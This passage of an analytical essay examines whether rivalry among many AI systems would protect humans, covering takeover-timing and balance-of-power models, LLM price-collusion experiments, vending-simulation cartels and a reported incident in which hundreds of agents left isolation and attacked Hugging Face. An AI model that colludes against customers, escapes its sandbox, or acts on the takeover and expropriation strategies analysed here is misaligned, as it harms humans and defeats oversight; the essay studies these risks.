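This result holds only if the spoils come mainly from Jones. If killing Brown were just as profitable, Smith would still prefer to start with Brown. So it depends on whether humans hold more useful resources than the AIs do, relative to how hard those resources are to take.

Amengual and Toral also study a version in which a hit converts the target to the shooter's opinion, so each success strengthens the shooter's side. The game ends when everyone agrees. All three players still do best to aim at their strongest opponent, so nobody singles out the weakest. Even so, the weakest loses its advantage, and its opinion prevails only 23% of the time, compared with 39% for the strongest.

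### Stopping a rival or copying it

The fourth premise could hold even if AIs aren't distracted, as long as they have a selfish reason to defend humans. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* suggests that an AI might prevent a rival from exterminating humans if it thought the rival would benefit more than it would. This condition matters because an AI that objects to a rival's gain can either stop the rival or take the same amount for itself.

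In the earlier example, humans hold 400 units and twenty AIs hold 30 each. Now one AI is about to take 2 units from humans. A second AI cares only about its share of the AIs' combined holdings, and stopping the first would use up 1 of its own units.

| What the second AI does | Its share of what the AIs hold |
|---|---|
| Stops the first AI | 4.84% |
| Does nothing | 4.98% |
| Takes 2 units from humans as well | 5.30% |

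Stopping the first AI is the second AI's worst choice, because the second would use its own resources while the other eighteen shared the benefit. This would be better than doing nothing only if it took less than about 0.1 units. If there were only two AIs, the second would use up to 1.9 units to stop the first, because it would get all the benefit. Adding AIs can therefore make dominance by any one of them less likely while weakening each one's reason to protect humans.

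The other nineteen AIs could pool resources to stop the thief. Each would then be better off than if they all did nothing, even if it had to contribute more than one unit. But each would prefer that the others contribute instead, so they would need some kind of agreement or rule. Copying the thief also remains tempting, because an AI that takes 2 units keeps up with its rival without fighting anyone.

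AIs have more reason to resist a rival that could seize everything suddenly. If one AI could take all 400 units at once, the second AI's share of what the AIs hold would fall from 5% to 3%. It would be willing to spend about 12 of its own 30 units to prevent that, even without help. The balance of power therefore offers humans some protection against an AI that tries to take everything quickly, but much less against twenty AIs that each take a little.

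Rival states have preserved a balance of power at a third party's expense before. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, and sharing the land helped keep any of the three from gaining too much on the others. This happened to a state with its own army, so a weak party can't assume that rivals will compete to protect it.

The timing model doesn't support the premise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it is a poor fit for conflicts between AIs and humans, partly because humans have no equivalent of an AI's rise or lag. They also expect disempowering humanity to look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Their model is about which AIs survive and doesn't cover what the survivors would leave to humans.

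### If one AI in ten is on our side

Their own reason for preferring many AIs is instead that humans are more likely to find allies among them. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned with humans. In a large population of AIs, about 10% will be aligned, so humans will almost certainly have some advocates. Humans might also join coalitions with AIs that don't share their values, much as small states gain influence by allying with larger ones.

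This replaces a gamble on a single AI with a fairly predictable minority. Whether that is better depends on how many advocates humans need. With twenty AIs and independent 10% chances, the odds are:

| Aligned AIs needed | Chance that at least this many of twenty are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Humans do better with twenty AIs than with one if up to four aligned AIs are enough to protect them, but worse if they need five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that humans need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, but they don't estimate how large it is. They also mention that aligned AIs might be slightly less capable than others because they work under more constraints, which would raise the number needed.

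The chances may not be independent either. If all twenty AIs are copies of one model, humans face the same odds as with a single AI. Greater variety would make the population more predictable, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it could also make the systems harder to align using a single method.

Even if 10% of the AIs are reliably aligned, they may be unable to do much. For humans to keep their resources, the aligned AIs would have to deter the other 90% from taking them, or compete well enough on humans' behalf to replace what is taken. In the world of twenty AIs, two aligned AIs would face eighteen others with nine times their combined resources. The two might still succeed if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, or if the eighteen disagree among themselves.

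A more optimistic argument compares a dangerous AI to a criminal. Some people would do great harm if they could, but societies generally keep them in check because most people cooperate. Other AIs could restrain a rogue one in the same way, as long as enough of them are aligned and attack doesn't have a large advantage over defence. Developers could then learn from the failure and build the next AI better, whereas a mistake with a single dominant AI might be permanent.

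The argument seems right about a lone rogue in a mostly well-behaved population. But the 10% thought experiment assumes roughly the reverse, with nine in ten AIs unaligned. The argument also depends on the other AIs recognising the rogue's behaviour as something to stop. An AI that tries to seize a power grid would stand out, but one that gains a little at human expense every year might not, especially if most of the others do the same.

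### Would rivalry make AIs attack too early?

Rivalry could also affect when AIs try to take control from humans. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring. They argue that an AI with many rivals can't safely wait until it is strong enough to succeed, so we should expect early attempts that fail.

Suppose an AI wants to control everything and has a 2% chance of defeating humans today. If it succeeded, all the AIs would then struggle for control, each with an equal chance of winning. There are two AIs now, so its overall chance is 1%. In three years, its chance of defeating humans will be 20%. If there are ten AIs by then, its overall chance will be 2%, so it should wait. If there are fifty, its overall chance will be 0.4%, so it should attack now, although it will almost certainly fail. People would learn from the attempt and could improve their defences before a stronger AI tried.

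The argument is strongest for AIs that want everything and gain nothing from peace. An AI with milder ambitions might prefer a secure, modest share of resources to a 1% chance of ruling the world. Rivalry among such AIs may then produce few early attacks and so few warnings. An AI could also keep its options open by gaining resources slowly and legally, which would cause less alarm than a failed takeover.

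Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, suggests a more worrying reason to attack early. If there are two misaligned AIs, one might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other. He mentions this in a single sentence and doesn't model it. Both arguments imply that rivalry would bring attacks forward, but they differ over whether an early attack is a desperate gamble or a useful first step.

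Saklakov's model of a single AI can help show what the disagreement depends on. The AI receives 1 unit of reward at each step and values each future step 1% less than the one before. There is a 1% chance at each step that humans shut it down. It can remove that risk permanently by taking control, which always succeeds but carries a penalty. Saklakov calculates that the AI should take control if the penalty is below 48.75 units.

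The calculation changes if a rival also has a 4% chance of destroying the AI at each step. If defeating humans would also end the threat from the rival, taking control is worth more than before, and the AI should be willing to give up about 82 units for it. If the rival would remain just as dangerous, the AI should be willing to give up only about 2 units, because it probably wouldn't survive long enough to enjoy its freedom from humans.

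So a rival can make attacking humans either much more attractive to an AI or hardly worthwhile. As in the duel with spoils, the effect depends on how much beating humans would improve the AI's position against its rivals. Control of data centres and power plants would probably help a great deal, which counts in favour of Saklakov's suggestion. But fighting humans would also use up the AI's resources and reveal its intentions, and a rival could attack while it was occupied.

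The model assumes that every takeover succeeds, so we can't use it to judge whether early attacks would fail. Saklakov conjectures that peace among several AIs requires each of them to expect that seizing power would leave it worse off, because a single attacker could draw the rest into a conflict. This is much more pessimistic than the comparison with criminals, which allows for some AIs that would attack if they could. He doesn't prove the conjecture, and it would be less plausible if the other AIs could contain an attacker without losing much.

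### Casualties of a war between AIs

Wars between AIs could also harm humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that such wars might be long and inconclusive, with humans as a "civilian casualty". This could happen even if many of the AIs were aligned, since an AI fighting for its survival may be unable to protect people. The defences that stop any AI from winning could also prolong the war.

Humans take a large risk once with a single dominant AI, but with many rival AIs they may face a smaller risk every year for as long as the rivalry lasts. Suppose humans are otherwise safe among many AIs, but there is a 5% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After 45 years, their chance of having survived falls to 10%, the same as with a single AI in the thought experiment. If the chance of war is 1% a year, it takes about 229 years to fall that far.

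Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent conflict could make it safer to gamble on a single AI, though they tentatively judge that humans would be better off with many. They are also unsure about encouraging more AI projects to bring this about. More projects would shorten the lags between AIs and make a single winner less likely, but would also make it harder for people to detect and disable dangerous AIs, or to agree not to build them. They are more confident in measures that would help with either one AI or many, such as automated tools for finding and fixing security flaws.

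## Whether AI agents would stay rivals

The argument that competition protects humans depends on AIs continuing to resist one another. If they could easily settle their differences, twenty rivals might become a single bloc. The argument that competition squeezes humans also starts from rivalry, but an agreement among the AIs could make the squeeze worse. They would spend less on guarding against each other, and they might stop bidding against each other for what humans sell.

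AIs have a reason to look for agreements, because fighting is wasteful. Suppose two AIs, A and B, hold 60 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 12 units and give the winner the other 48. If A has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 28.8 units from a war and B expects 19.2. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 28.8 and 40.8 units. They still have to agree on a split, and each has to believe that the other will keep to it.

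### Four routes to agreement

The most direct way for AIs to check that a deal will hold is to inspect each other. A gives B a copy of its code and learned parameters, B checks whether A would keep the deal, and then they swap roles. Each must also confirm that the copy it received matches the system actually running. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that AIs could check in this way whether a partner would steal from them. If existing AIs proved too hard to read, they could redesign themselves to be easier for one another to understand.

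To cooperate by reading each other's source code, AIs would need a far better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares this to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. With that understanding, a company that holds an AI's parameters could inspect them too, but no human could offer their own mind for inspection in return. The AI would have to rely on the human's word or on a contract.

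Two AIs that don't trust each other might still trust a third that they built together. They would agree on terms, design a system to enforce them, watch each other build it, and give it enough power to punish either of them. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi calls this a treaty bot and warns that one builder could hide a flaw in it. If one builder plants five flaws and the other has an independent 90% chance of finding each, there is a 41% chance that at least one is missed.

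Humans could sign such a treaty, but they would probably have to take the enforcer's design on trust. The supplement argues that humans are unlikely to have the skill to propose a trustworthy design or to tell which of the AIs' proposals would cheat them. Assadi sees the same difficulty for any less sophisticated party, so weaker AIs might be excluded along with humans.

The AIs could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two ways for two companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the company works for its owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

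Combining goals is harder than it sounds. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants stamps, and each of their 60 units can make one of either. They agree that A's goal should have a weight of 60% and B's 40%, and build a successor that maximises

0.6 × clips + 0.4 × stamps

The successor makes 60 clips and no stamps, because each clip adds more to its score than a stamp does. B would have done better to fight. If the successor instead maximises clips^0.6 × stamps^0.4, it makes 36 clips and 24 stamps, and both AIs do better than in a war. So the AIs have to agree on how to combine their goals as well as on the weights. They also need goals that they can write as formulas, and current language models don't seem to have such goals.

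Humans could take part in a merger only if someone could state what humans want precisely enough to include it, and could check that the successor did include it. Dai adds in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. The second AI would be handing its resources to a successor that the first AI's owners could switch off. If merging is a large advantage, the AIs most obedient to humans might lose out to the rest.

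The last route needs no negotiation, because the AIs are copies of one model. The supplement counts any number of copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same end. But copies can have goals that are worded the same and still be rivals, for example if each wants to own the most land for itself.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that developers are on course to build models whose copies see themselves as a single entity. He argues that each new model gets better at pursuing its own task in its own conversation, and that when models work together, one usually directs the others. The people who write the instructions can influence whether copies work together, for example by giving them conflicting tasks. That influence lasts only as long as the copies give their instructions priority over anything they have in common.

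### Why agreement might stay hard

Soares, Yudkowsky and Dai describe what AIs much more capable than today's might do. Assadi agrees that AIs will probably coordinate better than people, but doesn't agree that their coordination problems will disappear. He draws on bargaining theory, in which even fully rational parties can fail to agree because they have private information or can't commit to a deal.

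Private information would be enough to cause a war between A and B. Suppose A believes it has a 60% chance of winning, but B knows something about its own defences that A doesn't and believes it has a 70% chance. A won't accept less than 28.8 units and B won't accept less than 33.6, so they need 62.4 units between them and have only 60 to share. B could try to prove its strength, but showing A its defences might also show A how to get past them.

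Commitment would be a problem even if they agreed about the odds. Suppose A is growing, and its chance of winning a war will soon rise from 60% to 90%. B can expect 19.2 units from a war today but only 4.8 from a war later. If they make peace today, A could demand almost everything later. A has no way to commit now to smaller demands, so B might attack today, although both would prefer a lasting peace.

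Inspection, a trusted enforcer or a merger would help with both problems, so the dispute is largely about whether they would work. Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also isn't sure that sharing parameters gives AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can be scanned too. That seems to understate the AIs' advantage, because a rival with a copy of an AI could run it through thousands of test situations, which nobody can do with a brain scan. However, the AI might recognise the tests, and the rival could also search the copy for weaknesses.

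The engineer Eric Drexler gave a different reason for doubt in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that people can make collusion among AIs unlikely by using many systems that differ in training, knowledge and purpose. A plot to deceive people may need every system involved to go along, since a single honest one could expose the others. If each of twenty systems has a 95% chance of going along and they choose independently, the chance that all twenty do is 36%. It rises to 95% if the systems are identical copies that always make the same choice.

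Drexler had in mind systems whose roles and communications people control. AIs that choose their own partners could exclude any that seemed likely to reveal their plans. The argument is also weaker when humans lose resources slowly, because that doesn't require secrecy or the participation of every AI.

Today's agents are a long way from merging. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that agents have trouble treating each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. But they could stop competing without being good at this.

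### Price-fixing without a conversation

Economists have tested whether language models that run rival firms will compete on price. Customers, the third party here, benefit when these firms undercut each other instead of keeping prices high.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or that the rival was a computer. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm had chosen the most profitable response to the other's current price, both would have charged 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would have charged 1.92.

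The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. With the first set, which repeated that profit was the priority, the agents earned close to what a monopolist would. With the second, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, they charged an average of about 1.69. The small change in wording made a large difference, but the agents charged more than the competitive price in both cases. GPT-5.2, a model released two years later, charged an average of 1.79 with the first set.

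The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the experiment to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This falls well short of an agreement, since neither agent promised anything. Each held back from cutting prices because it expected the other to retaliate, much as AIs in a balance of power might, and customers paid more as a result.

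They found something similar when agents were buying. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. When the instructions emphasised that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, so the seller got only about 77% of what it was worth. When the instructions emphasised that higher bids win more often, the agents bid almost the full value. Humans selling land to AIs would be in the seller's position, and a few cautious bidders could cost them a lot of money even if the bidders never communicated.

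### Do different models compete harder?

If Drexler is right about diversity, firms that run different models should find it harder to keep prices up. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using a market of four firms and inexpensive models from four developers. Lee tried eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and again the agents couldn't communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee scored profits so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

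| Models running the four firms | Profit score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Customers did best in the most diverse market, where the average price was 1.41. This fits Drexler's argument, but the evidence is weak. The difference from the single-model markets loses statistical significance after correction for the number of mixtures Lee tested. Mixing two models sometimes left customers worse off, and mixing had no significant effect across all the mixed markets together. The result may depend more on which models are present than on how many kinds there are. For instance, GPT firms never settled on a price, and two of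 them were enough to keep most markets unsettled.

Low profits are not always a sign of competition. Firms in the all-GPT market earned less than competitive firms would because they usually charged too much, which hurt customers without benefiting the sellers. Similarly, in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm opened at a price of 3.00 and none tried hard enough to move, so the price stayed there. Agents can evidently settle on a shared rule without any skill at bargaining, even when the rule is bad for all of them.

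Coordination also survived some cheating. Gemini opened at the highest price and tended to keep market prices high, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms in the same markets, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

### Truces between vending machines

These agents could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, each model runs a vending machine at the same location and can email its competitors. Futurism describes an early round in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

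In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, three models from different developers, ran vending machines for a simulated year and emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

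TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could be illegal, but it later moved towards similar schemes, including proposals to divide up the products.

This supports Assadi's point about commitment. Three capable models could talk freely and all stood to gain from a price floor, but they couldn't rely on each other. Still, this offers customers little reassurance, because they saved only one cent a bottle when Sol first broke its promise.

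It isn't clear whether better models collude more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the gap could be luck. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors, so collusion hasn't risen with every new model.

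In all of these experiments, agents are told to make money in a toy market, usually with nobody enforcing competition law. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested the effect of enforcement. According to Lee's summary, an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but telling the agents not to collude did not. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

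### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents cooperating against instructions happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on a difficult cybersecurity task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated it. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said this figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

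Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy among the cooperating agents. The agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the others. Axios also says that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority joined the attack.

These agents all belonged to one developer and were working on the same kind of test, and one agent could succeed without hurting another's chances. The incident therefore shows that agents from a single developer can organise themselves without permission, but not that rivals from different developers would do the same when they want the same land or money.

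It may not even show that the agents shared a goal. Goedecke quotes the reasoning of one agent that had received a request for help: "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit." The agent then considered that the group might find a method it could use. Goedecke takes this to mean that agents don't treat each other's tasks as their own, and help only when they expect something in return. One agent's reasoning can't establish this for all 1,200. But if he is right, 700 agents cooperated in an attack only because each saw some use in it, without merging or caring about one another.

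### Agreeing on everything or only on what outsiders hold

A merger, or a treaty covering all the AIs' resources, has to settle their claims on each other. The AIs need to know how strong each of them is and to believe that the deal will hold as their strength changes. The obstacles Assadi describes are serious for such an agreement, and no experiment has come close to one.

AIs can agree on what to do with humans' resources without settling those questions. In the world where humans have 400 units and twenty AIs have 30 each, the AIs could divide the humans' units equally, so that each gets 20 and ends up with 50. No AI would gain on any other, so none would have a balance-of-power reason to object. They could keep their own goals and go on guarding their own property, as the European powers did while dividing up Africa.

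AI agents may not even need to discuss how to divide resources. An equal split is an obvious rule, and each AI might follow it because it expects the others to. Economists call such a rule a focal point. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Lee describes, two firms run by language models could each sell two products. Without communicating, each stopped selling the product that the other could make more cheaply. The firms remained separate and kept their own profits, but they no longer competed for the same customers.

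A limited agreement can also survive a fair amount of cheating. If twenty AIs agree to split the humans' 400 units equally and one takes 30 instead of 20, the humans still lose all 400, and the other nineteen AIs lose about half a unit each, which may not be worth a fight.

Whether humans gain when such an agreement breaks down depends on how the AIs get what they want. Sol had to offer customers a lower price to win their business, so they gained a little when it cheated. Likewise, a bidder that breaks an agreement has to offer the seller more. Humans benefit when AIs cheat on each other as long as the humans have something to trade and can choose whom to trade with. They lose this benefit if an AI takes things by force, because it doesn't need to offer them better terms.

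Dividing what humans hold could still cause disputes among the AIs. Twenty AIs can't easily split one power station, and a strong AI may refuse an equal share, which brings back the problem of proving how strong it is. A war over the resources might delay the humans' loss or use up some of the resources, but it wouldn't give the AIs a reason to return anything to humans.

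## Whether property rules among AIs would cover humans

AIs that own things and trade with one another need rules about who owns what. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law strong enough to stop AIs from robbing each other would protect humans too. If he is right, the AIs could not easily divide up human wealth and still trust one another.

### Why nobody robs the retired

Hanson compares humans among far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they can live comfortably among people whose values they don't share, but they need those people to obey the law so that the retirees' savings are safe. He thinks that if the machines keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, our savings could support us even in an economy we find very strange.

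Some readers objected that the machines might exterminate humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson replied that the rest of society could do the same to retirees or the idle rich today. He argued that people don't, partly because it would take a lot of effort to agree on victims who own enough to make it worthwhile, and partly because doing it once would make it easier to do again, so everyone would have more reason to fear being next. He quoted an example from an essay he wrote in 1994: if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be killed next week.

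A group is also harder to attack if its members live and work among everyone else. They hear early about any plan to attack them, and they can retaliate against the people proposing it or suggest a different victim. Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or that society sharply separates, such as slaves and free people. His reassurance therefore holds only if the machines gain power gradually and peacefully, obey the law at every step, and remain well integrated with the rest of society.

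Katja Grace initially doubted that law could restrain machines much more powerful than humans, but partly changed her mind. She thinks of law as a promise by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. This mechanism doesn't depend on human nature or on the victim's strength, so it might work among AIs. It would work less well if three AIs held as much power as everyone else combined, because three conspirators can organise much more easily than millions.

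Grace is less convinced by the example of retirees, because compassion may be what protects them. Groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, would be a better test of the law. She thinks societies usually treat these groups better than they would without law, but often take their property under the guise of justice. She says she hasn't looked into this extensively.

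Grace also worries about a clear dividing line between humans and AIs. With such a line, each AI could guess which side the others would take, which would reduce the need for risky recruiting. The AIs could also treat robbing humans as a special case, so none would need to fear being robbed next. She would therefore prefer a wide range of AIs and human–AI mixtures, all under the same law.

### Assadi and Alaska

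Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose. His central argument is that if a group of AIs then expropriated humans, each of them would have to worry that it might be next. Even an AI that felt safe would be worse off, because others would work and invest less, leaving it with less to buy.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war against Alaska. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't take Alaska's wealth is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

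He also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned farm produce between 1918 and 1921. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. These figures probably overstate the effect of expropriation, because Russia was also fighting a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who were using it to produce things. If humans no longer produced anything, taking their property would do less direct damage, so Assadi's argument depends on how much the seizure would frighten everyone else.

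Assadi doesn't think people respect property by instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically make skilled hunters share their kills, using ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. He concludes that modern property rights survive because they help large numbers of people deal with one another, and that they would be just as useful to AIs.

### How much fear would be enough?

None of these writers calculates how afraid the AIs would have to be. The following illustration is not taken from any of them. Suppose N AIs hold A units in total, divided equally, and can split the humans' H units equally at no cost. Each AI thinks there is a probability q that the precedent will later cost it everything it originally held, though by then it will have used its share of the humans' units. It gains H/N and expects to lose qA/N, so taking pays if:

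q < H/A

Adding AIs doesn't change the ratio between what each could gain by taking humans' property and what it would risk. In the earlier example, humans hold 400 units and twenty AIs hold 600, so each AI can gain 20 units and has 30 at risk. With two hundred AIs, each can gain 2 and has 3 at risk. In both cases, taking pays if an AI thinks its chance of losing everything is less than two in five. Adding AIs therefore protects humans only if it makes each AI think that loss is more likely.

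The amount that humans own makes a much larger difference:

| Humans hold | AIs hold | Taking pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 2/3 |
| 40 | 600 | 1/15 |
| 400 | 6,000 | 1/15 |

If the AIs expected to lose their spoils as well, the thresholds would be 2/5 in the first row and 1/16 in the others.

Alaska is therefore a rather favourable example. If other Americans own, say, $150 trillion, Alaska's wealth is less than 1% of theirs, and even a slight fear of losing their own property should be enough to protect it. Humans, by contrast, currently own almost everything. If AIs became able to take it while they still owned little, they would have a lot to gain and little to lose. The argument becomes stronger as AIs grow richer, which is a reason to hope that they become wealthy before they become strong enough to rob us.

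The damage to trade and investment could matter as much as the fear of being next. If it permanently reduced the AIs' 600 units by a tenth, they would lose 60. That would be enough to deter them from taking 40 units from humans, even if none of them feared being next, but not from taking 400.

A small theft might not cause the AIs much fear. They gain from taking a tenth of the humans' 400 units if doing so raises each AI's chance of losing everything by less than one in fifteen. A special tax on humans could easily meet that condition, since it would look much less like the end of property rights than a large seizure would. Like the balance of power, fear of a precedent therefore protects humans better against one large seizure than against many small ones.

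### Other rules the AIs could choose

Assadi recognises that AIs might replace existing property rights with a different rule. He considers three: a single superintelligent AI owns everything, only agents with superhuman coordination skills can own property, or only AIs can.

A single AI that could do everything itself would have no rivals to fear and no need for an economy. Such an AI would probably emerge only in a fast takeoff, in which one AI gets far ahead of everyone else. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in software progress at 5–10%. Such an explosion could happen if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software. He gives perhaps even odds that research has recently been this productive, although the evidence is weak. But he expects research to be less productive during a sudden explosion, because there would be no time to build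 many more chips and the AIs would have to generate all their own data.

Assadi expects AIs to be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others for a long time. During that time, they would have reason to work with humans and use human property law. He argues that by the time human labour was obsolete, AIs would be stuck with the property system they had inherited.

If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rights, but he doubts they will ever coordinate that well. He also doubts that they would rob humans just because they were much better at coordinating than we are. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, using legal arrangements far more sophisticated than anything available to a man selling ice cream on a beach, but the man's property is safe from Amazon. This example seems weaker once we consider that a government more powerful than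 Amazon protects the seller. If AIs held most of the power, humans would depend on the AIs themselves to enforce the law.

Assadi asks why AIs would unite against humans behind a rule that only AIs can own property, when they could form mixed coalitions with humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a split between AIs and humans more likely. Slave revolts, for example, have sometimes led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

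### Would a working AI expect to be next?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, suggests that AIs might instead take property only from those who no longer do useful work. An AI with a job could support this without worrying about its own property.

Assadi replies that the AI may not always have a job. He imagines three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing ability. The A AIs are useful now, but will probably become obsolete as newer AIs improve. They would then live on property they accumulated earlier, as the humans do, so they won't want a rule that the useless lose everything. Suppose an A AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it will become obsolete while it still has savings, and a 20% chance that other AIs would then apply the rule to it. That gives it a 10% chance of losing everything, which is enough to deter it if humans hold 40 units but far too low if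 they hold 400.

This works only for AIs that care what happens to their property later. An AI whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to plan for its retirement. Assadi would give property rights only to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across different situations, and he doesn't think current systems qualify.

Even long-lived AIs might not fear obsolescence if people could keep upgrading them. Filan describes a world in which the best possible AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might strike, or at least demand higher wages, if the best AIs took human property. Suppose the best AIs own 360 of the AIs' 600 units of property and could take 40 more from humans. They should leave the humans alone if they would lose more than about 11% of what they own in the strike.

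Filan objects that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap AIs may always be best for simple jobs. Both consider it an open question whether valuable computers would be easy to destroy.

Filan also worries that if one AI breaks the rule by expropriating humans, the others would have less reason to follow it. Even if each AI has only a 0.5% chance of irrationally doing this, there is a 63% chance that at least one of two hundred independent AIs will. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system. If they don't, adding more AIs could make humans less safe.

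### What if humans still have something to sell?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm. But they rely on trade between humans and AIs, and they model all the AIs as one player, which leaves out rivalry among AIs.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gains 5,000 units once. If both sides trade, each gains 3 units per exchange, so trade becomes more profitable than attack after 1,667 exchanges. The model leaves out discounting (valuing later gains less), which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 units, so attacking is better. Trade can be more profitable only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. It may be that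 small, because humans and AIs might make billions of exchanges in a short time.

Mutual attack is also an equilibrium in the model, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting than by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein suggest that giving AIs legal rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

The more important condition is that humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans had nothing to offer, their proposal would provide no safety, and AIs would do best to seize humans' resources immediately. But they think human labour could remain valuable even if AIs became better at everything. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that half hour.

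An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need those chips to live. But an AI short of energy may prefer to do the work itself, because humans use energy too. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Assadi wants his argument to hold even after human labour has become worthless. Trade might protect humans while they are still useful, and the AIs' fear of setting a precedent might protect them afterwards. Humans would then be relying on the weaker protection when they had the least bargaining power, though by then the AIs might be rich enough that human property would not tempt them much.

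### Hens, mice and pigs

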